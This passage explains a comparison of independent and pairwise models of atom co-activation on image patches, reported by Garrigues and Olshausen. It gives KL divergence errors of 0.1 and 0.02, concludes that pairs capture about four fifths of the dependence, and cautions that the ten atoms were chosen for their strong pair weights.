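How much these larger combinations matter depends on the data. Garrigues and Olshausen compared two models of which atoms in a group of ten were active on image patches. They measured error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the observed ones. The error was 0.1 for the model that treated the atoms as independent and 0.02 for the pairwise model. Pairs therefore accounted for about four fifths of the dependence in this group, but they had chosen these ten atoms because the pair weights among them were strong.
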